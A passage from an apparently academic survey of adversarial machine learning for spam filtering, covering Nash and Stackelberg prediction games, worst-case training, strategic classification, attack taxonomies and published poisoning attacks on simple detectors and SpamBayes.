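|---|---|---|
| E-mail provider | 0.957 / 0.924 | 0.912 / 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.958 / 0.976 |
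| Authors' mail | 0.961 / 0.944 | 0.903 / 0.912 |
| Public collection | 0.980 / 0.979 | 0.955 / 0.961 |

The Nash filter was better in every collection when the senders played the equilibrium, and worse when they did nothing. On the provider's mail, it gained 0.013 when they attacked and lost 0.033 when they didn't, so it would be worthwhile only if the provider considered an attack more than about 70% likely. For the mailing lists, about 15% would be enough.

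The main test used real mail from later dates, in chronological order. Brückner and colleagues divided each collection's test messages into 20 periods, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. They also included a worst-case filter like Globerson and Roweis's, whose Attacker could delete up to 25 words from each spam message. The table shows how often the method on the left was significantly better and how often it was significantly worse.

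| | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Worst-case filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57 / 8 | 59 / 5 | 57 / 5 |
| Nash support vector machine | 65 / 2 | 71 / 2 | 57 / 3 |
| Worst-case filter | 20 / 30 | 29 / 19 | |

The Nash filters had their largest advantage on the provider's mail. They had little advantage on the public collection, which covers only a few months, so its old and new messages were much alike. Brückner and colleagues reported results by training size only for the provider's mail, where the advantage shrank as they used more training messages, up to 3,200. A provider with millions of labeled messages might gain much less than these results suggest.

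The worst-case filter did worse than the ordinary support vector machine more often than it did better. This is consistent with the complaint that worst-case training is too pessimistic, but the worst-case and Nash filters differed in both the Attacker's motives and the changes it could make. The Attacker in the worst-case filter could only delete words, while the senders in the Nash game could also add them. At the equilibrium for Nash logistic regression on the provider's mail, senders added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2. Some of the Nash filters' advantage may come from this more realistic set of changes rather than from the Attacker's motives.

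The senders could also change legitimate mail, but in equilibrium they made fewer than two changes per legitimate message on average. This is realistic, since few people reword their messages to get past a filter.

The model's weakest point is ρ_A, the penalty for changing a message. Brückner and colleagues hoped to estimate it from the newest mail available for training, reasoning that spammers would already have begun to adapt. But changing ρ_A had almost no effect on performance on that mail, although it did affect performance on later mail. They concluded that ρ_A was difficult to estimate without labeled future mail or other knowledge of the senders, and used one fixed value for each Nash method.

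### Damage, profit and what the Attacker sees

A worst-case Attacker gains whenever the Learner loses. In Globerson and Roweis's original model, the Attacker would delete "thesis" from the legitimate message "thesis meeting regards", raising the message's score from −3.6 to −2.0, although no spammer earns money that way. The Learner has to guard against such deletions by relying less on its best evidence. Brückner and colleagues likewise pointed out that a fraudster's goal is not the exact opposite of a mail provider's. The fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while the provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives.

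Worst-case training is pessimistic, but it requires less knowledge of the Attacker. If the Attacker deletes no more than *K* features, the average loss on the training items cannot exceed the level that the Learner has calculated, whatever the Attacker's aims or skill. A Nash filter has no such guarantee because it is the best response to one particular set of changes. An Attacker who makes other changes may do more damage or, as the first test showed, may leave the Learner with a less accurate filter for no benefit.

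According to Brückner and colleagues, equilibrium play is rational only if both sides know both cost functions and minimize their own costs, the equilibrium is unique, and the two sides choose at the same time. The Learner can check mathematically whether the equilibrium is unique for the costs it has assumed, but it can't check whether spammers have those costs. The difficulty of estimating ρ_A suggests that it will often assume the wrong costs.

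Whether the two sides choose at the same time depends on the application. Brückner and colleagues thought a repeated simultaneous game was a reasonable model if the Learner can add each attack to its training data and update the filter. But a spammer with a test account can study a finished filter before sending anything. If the spammer's cost function is exactly the one assumed, seeing the Nash filter doesn't change its response, because the changes it makes at equilibrium are already its best response to that filter. But the Learner no longer has the same reason to choose the Nash filter. If it knows that the Attacker will see its choice, it can do at least as well by taking the response into account, as the row player does in Conitzer's example by committing to Down. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer studied the game in which the Learner moves first.

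## Stackelberg prediction games (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011)

Spammers write messages to get past an existing filter, and mail providers then retrain the filter on those messages. A leader-follower model of this cycle can have either side move first. The order matters because the follower knows what the leader has done before responding, so the leader has to anticipate that response. In several models from 2007 to 2010 the attacker leads, whereas in Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model the learner leads.

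### When the Attacker moves first

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* (2007), asked whether the cycle of evasion and retraining ever settles down. They extended the work in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010). Their Attacker first chooses a transformation *T*, such as multiplying a measurement by 3, and applies it to all its items. The Learner sees the result and trains the best classifier of a fixed type, *h*_T. The Attacker foresees this and picks the transformation with the highest expected gain:

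$$T^*=\arg\max_T W(T),\qquad W(T)=E\big[\,g(T,x)\cdot \mathbf 1\{h_T(x)\text{ is negative}\}\,\big]$$

Here *g*(*T*, *x*) is the profit from a transformed item *x* that gets through, and the average is over all malicious items after the transformation.

They gave the example of a program that detects hijacked computers by counting the e-mails each one sends per day. An attacker who cuts the number to almost zero escapes detection but earns nothing. If the Learner lowers the threshold too far, the program flags ordinary computers. At some number of e-mails, neither side gains by changing its strategy, and the Learner can then judge whether the detector is worth having.

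Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defended the order of play by pointing out that the Learner chooses what to measure and builds a first classifier before the game starts. In the game, it only adjusts the classifier's parameters once it notices that the data have changed, which takes much less effort than developing a new type of classifier.

The gain *W*(*T*) has no simple formula because every transformation leads to a different classifier. They estimated it by sampling transformed items and averaging the profit from those that passed. To find the best transformation, they used simulated annealing, a random search that always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts worse options to escape local peaks. It accepts worse options less often as the search goes on. The method is slow, and for the one-attribute simulations in the 2010 paper they checked a fine grid of transformations instead.

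In the 2007 simulations, each item had six attributes. The Attacker received 1 for each undetected item, minus a penalty *a* for each unit of change. When false positives and false negatives counted equally against the Learner, the Attacker gained 0.193 per item without changing anything and 0.495 when *a* was 0. Raising *a* to 0.2 reduced the gain to 0.204. This penalty seems to have outweighed the benefit of nearly all changes, although the random search may also have missed a better transformation. When a false positive counted ten times as much as a false negative and *a* was 0, the gain was 0.983, because the Learner did best by letting almost everything through.

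These calculations were meant for deciding which attributes are worth measuring. A 2008 poster from the same project, *A game theoretic framework for adversarial learning*, compares three attributes whose values follow bell curves of equal width in both classes. The calculation of the error without an attack assumes that the classes are equally common.

| Distance between class averages | Penalty for change | Error without attack | Error at equilibrium |
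|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The attribute that separates the classes best at first has the highest error at equilibrium, because the Attacker can change it without penalty. The best choice in the long run is the middle attribute, which is neither the most informative nor the hardest to change.

Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla also let the Attacker lead in a 2009 workshop paper. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes their 2010 version as a zero-sum game. Leading is never an advantage in a zero-sum game without randomization. In matching pennies, for example, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing always wins. A zero-sum model in which the Attacker leads can therefore make the Learner's position look better than it would be if spammers could study the filter first.

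### Why the Learner should lead

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued that spammers respond to filters that are already in place. Spammers write message templates, which networks of hijacked computers fill in and send. They design the templates to get low scores from current filters and can test them on those filters beforehand. If the Attacker led instead, it would reveal how future mail will differ before the Learner trained the filter. The Learner would then only have to train on the transformed messages, which Brückner and Scheffer thought contradicted the whole idea of an adversarial problem.

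Probing also undermines the simultaneous-move game, which assumes that the Attacker knows nothing about the filter. If the Learner moves first, it assumes that the Attacker knows the filter completely. Multiple equilibria also don't matter, because the Attacker sees the filter and doesn't have to guess which one it faces. The Learner still has to know the Attacker's costs and assume that the Attacker minimizes them.

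The order of play in each model suits its purpose. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' model helps predict how well an attribute will work after much retraining, while Brückner and Scheffer's is meant to choose the filter that a provider will install next.

### One optimization problem inside another

Brückner and Scheffer kept the cost functions θ_L and θ_A of their simultaneous-move game. The Learner's cost is its weighted loss on the changed messages *x*ᵢ′ plus a penalty on large weights *w*. The Attacker again stands for all senders, and its cost is its own weighted loss plus ρ_A/2 times the average squared distance between *x*ᵢ′ and the original *x*ᵢ. For each side, the factors *c* that weight the *n* messages add up to 1.

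Now the Attacker responds to *w*. Let *R*(*w*) be the set of responses that minimize θ_A for those weights. The Learner solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{x'\in R(w)}\ \theta_L(w,x')$$

The maximum covers cases where several responses are equally good for the Attacker. The Learner then prepares for the one that is worst for the Learner. The game is still not zero-sum, because the Attacker considers only its own costs and the Learner assumes the worst only about how the Attacker breaks ties.

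This is called a bilevel problem, since the solution of one optimization problem is a constraint in another. Such problems are NP-hard even when every cost and constraint is linear. Limits on what the Attacker can send cause much of the difficulty. Suppose a spammer can only keep a word or delete it. As the Learner gradually raises the weight of "pills", the spammer keeps the word until deleting it becomes worthwhile, then deletes it from every message at once. The Learner's cost jumps at that point, so an algorithm that improves the weights in small steps has no gradient to follow there. General methods for bilevel problems existed in 2011, but they did not always reach even a local optimum, and Brückner and Scheffer considered them suitable only for small problems.

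### Every message moves along the weights

Brückner and Scheffer avoided the jumps by letting the Attacker move a message to any point in the feature space. The Attacker then has no reason to move in any direction except along *w*, because a change at right angles to *w* adds to the cost without changing the score.

The size of the move follows from setting the slope of the Attacker's cost for one message to zero:

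$$c_{A,i}\,\ell_A'(w\cdot x_i',y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_A}{n}(x_i'-x_i)=0$$

Here ℓ_A′ is the slope of the Attacker's loss as the score rises. Solving for the changed message gives

$$x_i'=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'(w\cdot x_i',y_i)$$

A single number, τᵢ, therefore describes everything that the Attacker does to message *i*. Since *w*·*w* is ‖*w*‖², the message's new score is *w*·*x*ᵢ + τᵢ‖*w*‖². Substituting this into the Learner's cost gives one problem in place of two:

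$$\min_{w,\tau}\ \sum_i c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)\quad\text{for every }i$$

Brückner and Scheffer's largest collection had 541,713 features, so 400 altered messages would have more than 200 million feature values. The new problem instead describes the alterations with 400 numbers.

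The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that the Attacker's loss must be convex and have a continuous slope. Adding the squared distance then makes the function the Attacker minimizes strictly convex, so there is only one best response for each message. The second is that the feature space must be unrestricted, meaning that every combination of real values corresponds to some message. Several e-mails may have the same features, but the filter gives them the same score, so it makes no difference to the Learner which one the Attacker sends.

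A solution of the new problem is an equilibrium of the game, but finding one can be difficult because the problem is generally not convex. If the losses are smooth enough, standard software can efficiently find a point that meets the usual conditions for a local optimum, though a different filter might have a lower objective value.

Real e-mail does not satisfy the condition on the feature space, because a message can't contain a fraction of a word. To bring "pills cheap" down to the threshold of the seven-word example filter, the Attacker would need a τ of about −0.18, which means removing 37% of "pills" and 28% of "cheap" and adding 44% of "linguistics", 29% of "thesis", and smaller fractions of the other three words. Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on combinations of word features derived from the training messages, which can take any real value. These features satisfy the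 theorem's condition mathematically, but that doesn't ensure that a spammer could write a message with those values.

### Worst-case, linear and logistic losses

The choice of the Attacker's loss determines which messages move and how far. Brückner and Scheffer worked out three versions.

In the worst-case version, the Attacker's loss is the negative of the Learner's. The two losses can't both be convex unless they are linear, so the theorem does not apply. This version limits how far each message can move, and training repeatedly finds the most damaging change for the current weights. If the Learner uses the hinge loss, this is an instance of Teo and colleagues' support vector machine for worst-case changes.

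In the linear version, the Attacker's loss is the score itself, so its slope is always 1 and the move no longer depends on the message's score. If all messages matter equally, each *c* is 1/*n* and τ is −1/ρ_A.

For a filter with two features, weights *w* = (2, 1) and an Attacker's penalty of ρ_A = 10, τ is −0.1. Every message therefore moves by −0.1 times the weights, or (−0.2, −0.1). The first change lowers the score by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, a total of 0.5. The formula gives the same result, since ‖*w*‖² = 4 + 1 = 5 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

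An ordinary support vector machine is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. To meet these targets after the Attacker's move lowers each score by 0.5, spam must start at 1.5 or more and legitimate mail at −0.5 or less, so the required margins are 1.5 and 0.5. This is the support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor had applied to Chinese documents in 2003, except that the margins follow from the Attacker's costs instead of being set directly by the user. Doubling the weights to (4, 2) would quadruple the drop to 2.0, which gives the Learner an extra reason to keep its weights small. As ρ_A grows, the drop approaches zero and the result approaches an ordinary support vector machine.

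When every score falls by the same amount, the Learner can also compensate by adjusting the threshold. If the filter has a constant that training can set without a penalty, the linear version gives the same weights as ordinary training and adds the expected drop to the constant. Brückner and Scheffer's formula has no such separate constant, but their linear version may still owe some of its success to being stricter, which is a much simpler response to spammers than one would expect from the game.

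In the logistic version, the Attacker's loss is log(1 + *e*ᶻ) for a score of *z*. The slope of this loss is near 1 for high scores and near 0 for low ones, so a sender whose message already passes easily has little reason to change it. With the same weights and penalty, a message that scores 3 drops by about 0.46, and one that scores −3 drops by only about 0.02. Because the drop varies from message to message, the Learner can no longer compensate by shifting the threshold.

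### The test on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer used the same four collections as in the Nash case study, including the public one, TREC 2007. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in each collection, trained every filter on them, and repeated this 20 times. They tested the filters on 20 periods of later mail per collection, which again gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods.

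The table shows how often the filter on the left was significantly better and how often it was significantly worse.

| | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Teo and colleagues' filter | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic | 69 / 6 | 57 / 5 | 30 / 18 | 16 / 14 |
| Stackelberg, linear | 54 / 6 | 48 / 6 | 23 / 20 | 17 / 33 |
| Stackelberg, worst case | 50 / 8 | 29 / 0 | 10 / 39 | 2 / 57 |
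| Nash logistic regression | 72 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 40 / 6 | |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasized that the logistic version won more comparisons than it lost against every other method. But it was almost level with the Nash filter, and 50 of the 80 comparisons between the two showed no significant difference. The Nash filter also had the better record against the other three methods in the table. Changing the order of play therefore did not clearly improve accuracy. The choice of loss made more difference, since the worst-case version lost to the Nash filter 57 times and won twice.

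The experiment could not test the argument for letting the Learner lead. The spammers who wrote this mail were responding to other filters, or to none, so they would have sent the same messages whichever filter Brückner and Scheffer trained. The results show that preparing for a plausible Attacker helps a filter handle later mail, but they do not show how well the filter would work once spammers began to probe it.

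Another weakness is that Brückner and Scheffer chose ρ_A by cross-validation within the 400 training messages, which all came from the same early period. For the Nash filters, Brückner and colleagues later found that even the newest mail available for training gave almost no information about the right value.

On TREC 2007, where old and new messages are much alike, most methods did about equally well, with a slight advantage for the Nash filter and the linear and logistic Stackelberg filters. On the provider's mail, which covers almost three years, Brückner and Scheffer varied the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200. The game-based filters other than the worst-case version did significantly better than ordinarily trained filters, especially with few training messages. They took considerably longer to train, though the linear Stackelberg filter was the fastest of them, and the differences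 in running time grew with the number of training messages.

Brückner and Scheffer also counted how many words senders would add or delete per message in the logistic version. The table combines the two. Deletions were slightly more common in spam.

| ρ_A | Words changed per legitimate message | Words changed per spam message |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 32.2 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
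| 256 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The model penalizes changes by legitimate senders as heavily as changes by spammers, but legitimate senders make far fewer because their messages already have low scores. Brückner and Scheffer considered this realistic, except perhaps for newsletters, whose senders have to be careful about filters.

### Words that are present or absent

Li and Vorobeychik objected that the 2011 theorem requires an unrestricted feature space, although spam filters and malware detectors often use features that are only present or absent. They kept the Learner as the leader and treated every malicious training item as a separate Attacker, leaving legitimate items unchanged. Each Attacker would ideally send its original item. It looks for the lowest-cost change that gets past the filter, but sends the original if that cost exceeds its budget. In another version, the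 Attacker balances the cost of the change against how innocent the item looks.

Brückner and Scheffer also allowed the Attacker to swap a feature for an equivalent one, such as a synonym or a slightly different spelling. Counting edits overstates the difficulty of such a swap, because replacing a word counts as both a deletion and an addition even though the message keeps its meaning.

To find the best filter, Li and Vorobeychik wrote the game as a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables record which attack each Attacker chooses. Listing every possible attack would make the program far too large, so they started with a few attacks, found the best filter against them, calculated how the Attackers would respond, and added those responses to the list. They repeated this until the list stopped growing. They also grouped similar Attackers into 100 clusters to save time.

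In their tests, this filter did significantly better than the linear and logistic versions of the 2011 game. But the tests simulated the Attacker that the new filter was designed to counter, which gave it an advantage. The method could also handle only dozens of features, far too few for an ordinary spam filter.

Li and Vorobeychik's second method scales to thousands of features and did nearly as well. The Learner trains any ordinary classifier, finds each Attacker's best response, adds the responses to the training data as malicious items, and trains again. The Learner stops when there are no new responses, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds.

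When this procedure stops, the training data already contain every Attacker's best response to the final classifier. The training loss includes the loss from these responses as well as the loss on the other items, so it is guaranteed to be at least as high as the loss under attack. This guarantee covers only the training items, and it holds only if the responses are the best possible ones. If a program finds them by approximate search, a real attacker may find a more damaging one. The method still made classifiers considerably more robust in several tests where the Attacker behaved differently from the model.

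Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, also dropped the theorem's requirements that the Attacker's cost be convex and its best response unique. Their Attacker chooses a probability distribution and draws the words of new messages from it, instead of editing old messages. The probabilities can vary continuously even though each word is either present or absent. If several distributions suit the Attacker equally well, the Learner prepares for the one that would harm it most. On spam and fake reviews, they found that their filter predicted later data more accurately than Brückner and Scheffer's.

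An Attacker with this much freedom may produce nonsense. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* illustrates the problem with a fraudulent message warning that the recipient's account "has been compromised". Rewording it as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." gets it past a small test filter and gives the Attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters gives a lower loss, 0.443, so an unrestricted Attacker would send that instead. The paper therefore requires a minimum similarity to the original, measured with BERT, a language model that represents text as a list of numbers. The reworded message has a similarity of 0.992 and the random letters 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would rule out only the random letters. This constraint is not convex, so the 2011 method could not have used it.

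Faster algorithms for these less restricted games are still appearing. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) reports tests on four spam collections, including Ling-Spam and TREC 2007. It keeps the 2011 assumption that all senders, honest or not, want their mail to pass as legitimate.

### Versions with a guaranteed best solution

Another group of researchers gave up some realism to make the game solvable exactly. In 2020 Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding studied a version in which both sides have squared losses. The Learner predicts a number *y*, and the Attacker, who provides the data, wants the prediction to be *z* instead. Given the weights, the Attacker chooses *x*′ to minimize

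$$(w\cdot x'-z)^2+\gamma\|x'-x\|^2$$

where γ sets the penalty for changing the data. As in the 2011 theorem, the best move is along *w*, but now a short formula gives the new prediction:

$$w\cdot x'=\frac{w\cdot x+\alpha z}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}$$

The Attacker moves the prediction part of the way toward its target. With weights of (2, 1) and γ = 10, α is 0.5. If the prediction without manipulation is 3 and the Attacker wants 6, the manipulated prediction is (3 + 0.5 × 6)/1.5 = 4.

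The Learner's problem is to choose weights that bring these manipulated predictions as close as possible to the true values. The problem is not convex, because α depends on the weights and appears in the denominator, but Bishop and colleagues found its global optimum by repeated bisection. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) replaced the bisection with a single convex problem. Solving that problem still required a computationally intensive decomposition of a matrix with about as many rows and columns as there are features.

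*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) avoided the decomposition by changing the variables to

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}$$

Because ‖*w*‖² equals γα, the squares of the new variables always add up to 1:

$$\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}+\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}=1$$

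Every choice of weights is therefore a point on the surface of a sphere. The fraction also disappears, leaving an ordinary least-squares problem on that surface. The surface isn't convex, but long-established methods can find the global minimum of a quadratic function on it. The running time for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a simpler algorithm for the problem on the sphere. The algorithm alternates between solving a system of linear equations and moving the result back onto the sphere. The matrix in the equations never changes, so the algorithm factorizes it only once. With 15,000 artificial examples and 30,000 features, almost all zero, it took 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the best earlier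 method for the sphere and 342 seconds for the 2021 convex method. With 90,000 examples, the earlier sphere method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the new algorithm took 9.0.

These solutions are optimal only under the costs the model assumes. Wei and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial data and on records about wine, buildings and insurance, using simulated targets for the Attacker. The algorithms address the computational difficulty that Brückner and Scheffer faced, at least for squared losses, but they don't help a Learner discover the Attacker's goals or the cost of its changes.

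### Followers who are not hostile

In strategic classification, a line of research named after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, the Learner moves first, as in the 2011 game. The Learner publishes a rule, and people then change their features, which takes effort or money, to get a better decision. These people need not be enemies of the Learner. A loan applicant may change payment habits to raise a credit score without wishing to harm the bank.

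Performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, is more general still. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) define it as the study of predictions that change what they are meant to predict. A navigation app may recommend the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested, though none of them is trying to mislead the app. The change can even be welcome. Some American school districts predict which students may fail to graduate so that teachers can help them, and hope the help will prove the predictions wrong.

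In place of an Attacker's cost function, the theory uses a distribution map *D*, which gives the distribution of data that follows when the Learner installs a model with parameters *w*. The Stackelberg prediction game is a special case in which the Attacker's best response determines *D*(*w*). Let Risk(*w*, *D*) be the average loss of model *w* on data from the distribution *D*. A model *w*_S is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it brings about, and a model *w*_O is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss on its own data:

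$$w_S=\arg\min_w\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(w,D(w_S)\big),\qquad w_O=\arg\min_w\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(w,D(w)\big)$$

In Conitzer's example, Up is stable because the row player has no reason to switch after the column player responds to it. Committing to Down is optimal but not stable, because the row player would rather switch to Up once the column player has responded.

A mail provider makes this switch every time it retrains on the latest spam. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the losses and the distribution map are sufficiently well behaved, whereas the spam game of 2004 oscillates. But the stable model may be worse than the one a Stackelberg leader would choose and keep.

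The optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. The Learner can check stability using only the data that follow a model's installation, but to check optimality it must also know how the data would change under every alternative. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a Learner that knows the distribution map well enough can simulate these changes. Otherwise it has to estimate the map from the data it has seen, and any error in that estimate can lead it to choose the wrong model.

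## How attack taxonomies took over the optimizing attacker

The six cases describe quite different Attackers. The table puts worst-case learning and the simultaneous-move game in separate rows because only the game gives the Attacker goals of its own.

| Model | Attacker's objective | How cost enters | What the Attacker knows | What it may change | Who moves first | Does the Learner adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
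| Adversarial classification (2004) | Highest gain from delivered spam after costs | Subtracted from the gain | The original filter and both sides' utilities | Any feature of its own items | Learner, without anticipating the Attacker | Yes, it replaces the filter |
| Good-word attacks (2004–2008) | Getting blocked spam through with few words | As a count of words, with queries counted separately | Word lists, or the labels of test messages | It can add words | Learner | Yes, by retraining |
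| ACRE (2005) | A negative item at or near the MAC | As the quantity to minimize | The type of classifier, its features, one item of each class, labels of queries | Any feature | Learner | No |
| Near-optimal evasion (2010) | A negative item within a factor 1+ε of the MAC | As the quantity to minimize | That one class is convex, and labels of queries | Any feature, by any amount | Learner | No |
| Worst-case learning (2006) | The greatest loss for the Learner | Only as a limit of *K* deletions | The weights | It can delete features, even from innocent items | Learner | It prepares in advance |
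| Simultaneous-move game (2009–2012) | Low scores for all senders' messages | As a penalty on changes | Both cost functions, but not the filter | Any feature of any message, by any amount | Neither | It prepares in advance |
| Stackelberg prediction game (2011) | Low scores for all senders' messages | As a penalty on changes | The filter | Any feature of any message, by any amount | Learner | It prepares in advance |

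All of these models fix the list of features in advance, so the Attacker can change only the features' values. In these models, a spammer who moves the advertisement into a picture has just deleted every word. The models also fix the true labels, so a disguised advertisement is still spam however much it changes. They measure the Attacker's success with a single number. Lowd and Meek used such a number for good-word attacks, but only to score the attack afterwards.

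The models differ most in the role of cost. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer gives up if a disguise costs more than it earns, while the ACRE model includes no profit to weigh against the cost. Worst-case learning limits how much the attacker can change but assigns no cost to changes within that limit. In the prediction games, the attacker may incur costs for changes that don't get the message through. The models also differ in what the attacker knows, which ranges from the filter's exact weights to a list of common words.

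### Three axes and a game

While some researchers were modeling spammers, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from computer security. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, asked how an enemy could attack any system that learns, using network intrusion detection as their example. They sorted attacks along three axes, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later extended:

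- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the classifier already makes.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets malicious items through as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually false positives, that the system becomes useless.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one item or a few, while an indiscriminate attack can succeed with any item from a broad class.

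The axes are independent, so they give eight kinds of attack. In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages that say "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only records which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may let the advertisement through. The attack is targeted if the spammer needs that particular advertisement to pass, and indiscriminate if any of several versions would do.

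Most of the attacks in the six cases are exploratory integrity attacks. Barreno and colleagues put good-word attacks and ACRE in this category when they sorted the existing literature in 2010. They discussed Dalvi and colleagues' game, and Globerson and Roweis's training method, as defenses against exploratory attacks. ACRE interested them because it gave the attacker a cost function over items, whereas other researchers considered only whether an item got through.

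They also described each attack as a game. In the exploratory version, the defender first chooses a learning procedure *H*, such as a support vector machine with particular settings. The attacker then chooses a procedure *A* for producing the items that the classifier will face. Training on data *X* gives the classifier *f* = *H*(*X*), and *A* uses whatever the attacker knows about *X* and *f* to produce a set of items *E*. The defender's total cost is

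$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\big(x,\,f(x),\,y\big)$$

where *C* depends on the item, the label it gets and its true label. In the causative version, the attacker also chooses a procedure that influences *X*. The influence axis therefore determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine which errors have a high cost. In a targeted integrity attack, for example, nearly all the cost falls on a few false negatives.

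Barreno called this a "cost-sensitive game" in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008). The cost *C* applies only to the message that arrives, whereas *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*)) in Dalvi and colleagues' model is the spammer's cost of turning the original message into another. Both the thesis and the 2010 paper assume, for simplicity, that the game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Barreno and colleagues recognized that a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less, which limits how far a spammer will go. But under the zero-sum assumption, an advertisement worth half as much to the spammer must also do half as much harm to the mail provider, which is hardly true of a garbled message in somebody's inbox.

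The defender moves first in this game, an order that already appeared in Barreno's thesis, three years before Brückner and Scheffer argued that the Learner should lead. The attacker can use any procedure *A*, good or bad. Only the remark that the players minimize cost introduces the assumption that they optimize. Unlike Brückner and Scheffer, Barreno and colleagues did not solve the game for the defender's best choice. They used it to describe attacks and to look for ways a defender could interfere, for example by limiting the information about *X* and *f* available to *A*.

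They did describe one game in which the Learner replies in every round. The Learner runs several classifiers, called experts, each perhaps built to resist different attacks, and combines their predictions according to how well each has done so far. The Learner's regret is the difference between its own total cost and that of the best single expert in hindsight. In some versions of the game, the Learner can bring its average regret per round toward zero even if the attacker controls all the data. This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's costs or skill, unlike the reply that Dalvi and colleagues calculated. But the Learner can have low regret and still do badly if all the experts do badly.

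### Optimal attacks on training

When the Berkeley group analyzed attacks in detail, they also looked for the best possible attack, but they measured the attacker's effort by the number of items it had to supply. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues studied a simple detector that flags everything outside a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, then retrains on all the items it has accepted. The attacker's goal is to move the sphere until it covers a particular malicious item.

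The best plan is to place each new point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of that item. If all the training data come from the attacker, the *i*-th point lies one radius from the average and makes up 1/*i* of the data, so it moves the center by 1/*i* of a radius. After *M* points, one per round of retraining, the center has moved by

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1M$$

radii. Moving it 3 radii takes 11 points, and moving it 6 takes 227. If the detector starts with *N* ordinary items, moving the center *D* radii takes at least *N*(*e*ᴰ − 1) points. With 100 ordinary items and a distance of 3 radii, that is about 1,900. The attacker's effort therefore grows exponentially with the distance, which is the kind of guarantee that Lowd and Meek had hoped to find for evasion.

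The same approach appears in the group's attacks on SpamBayes, the free filter that Wittel and Wu had tested with padded messages. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off. The optimal attack message contains every possible word, because training on it as spam raises the spam score of any future message. Such a message is impossible to write, so the attacker uses a dictionary or a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet. Barreno reports that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable with a dictionary attack. A second attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. It succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker knew enough of the message's words.

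Neither analysis uses a cost function like Dalvi and colleagues'. The attacker isn't trying to sell anything with a message that contains a whole dictionary, so it doesn't matter that the message would fail as an advertisement. The limit on the attack is how much of the training data the attacker can supply.

### What the attacker can do and know

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) groups several of the earlier models under the heading "cost-based evasion": Dalvi and colleagues' game, ACRE, near-optimal evasion, and later games solved for equilibria. According to the paper, other work on evasion had tacitly assumed that the attacker wants its items to stay valuable, and these models made that assumption explicit. The paper lists good-word attacks and the deletion of telltale features separately, among attacks without an explicit cost.

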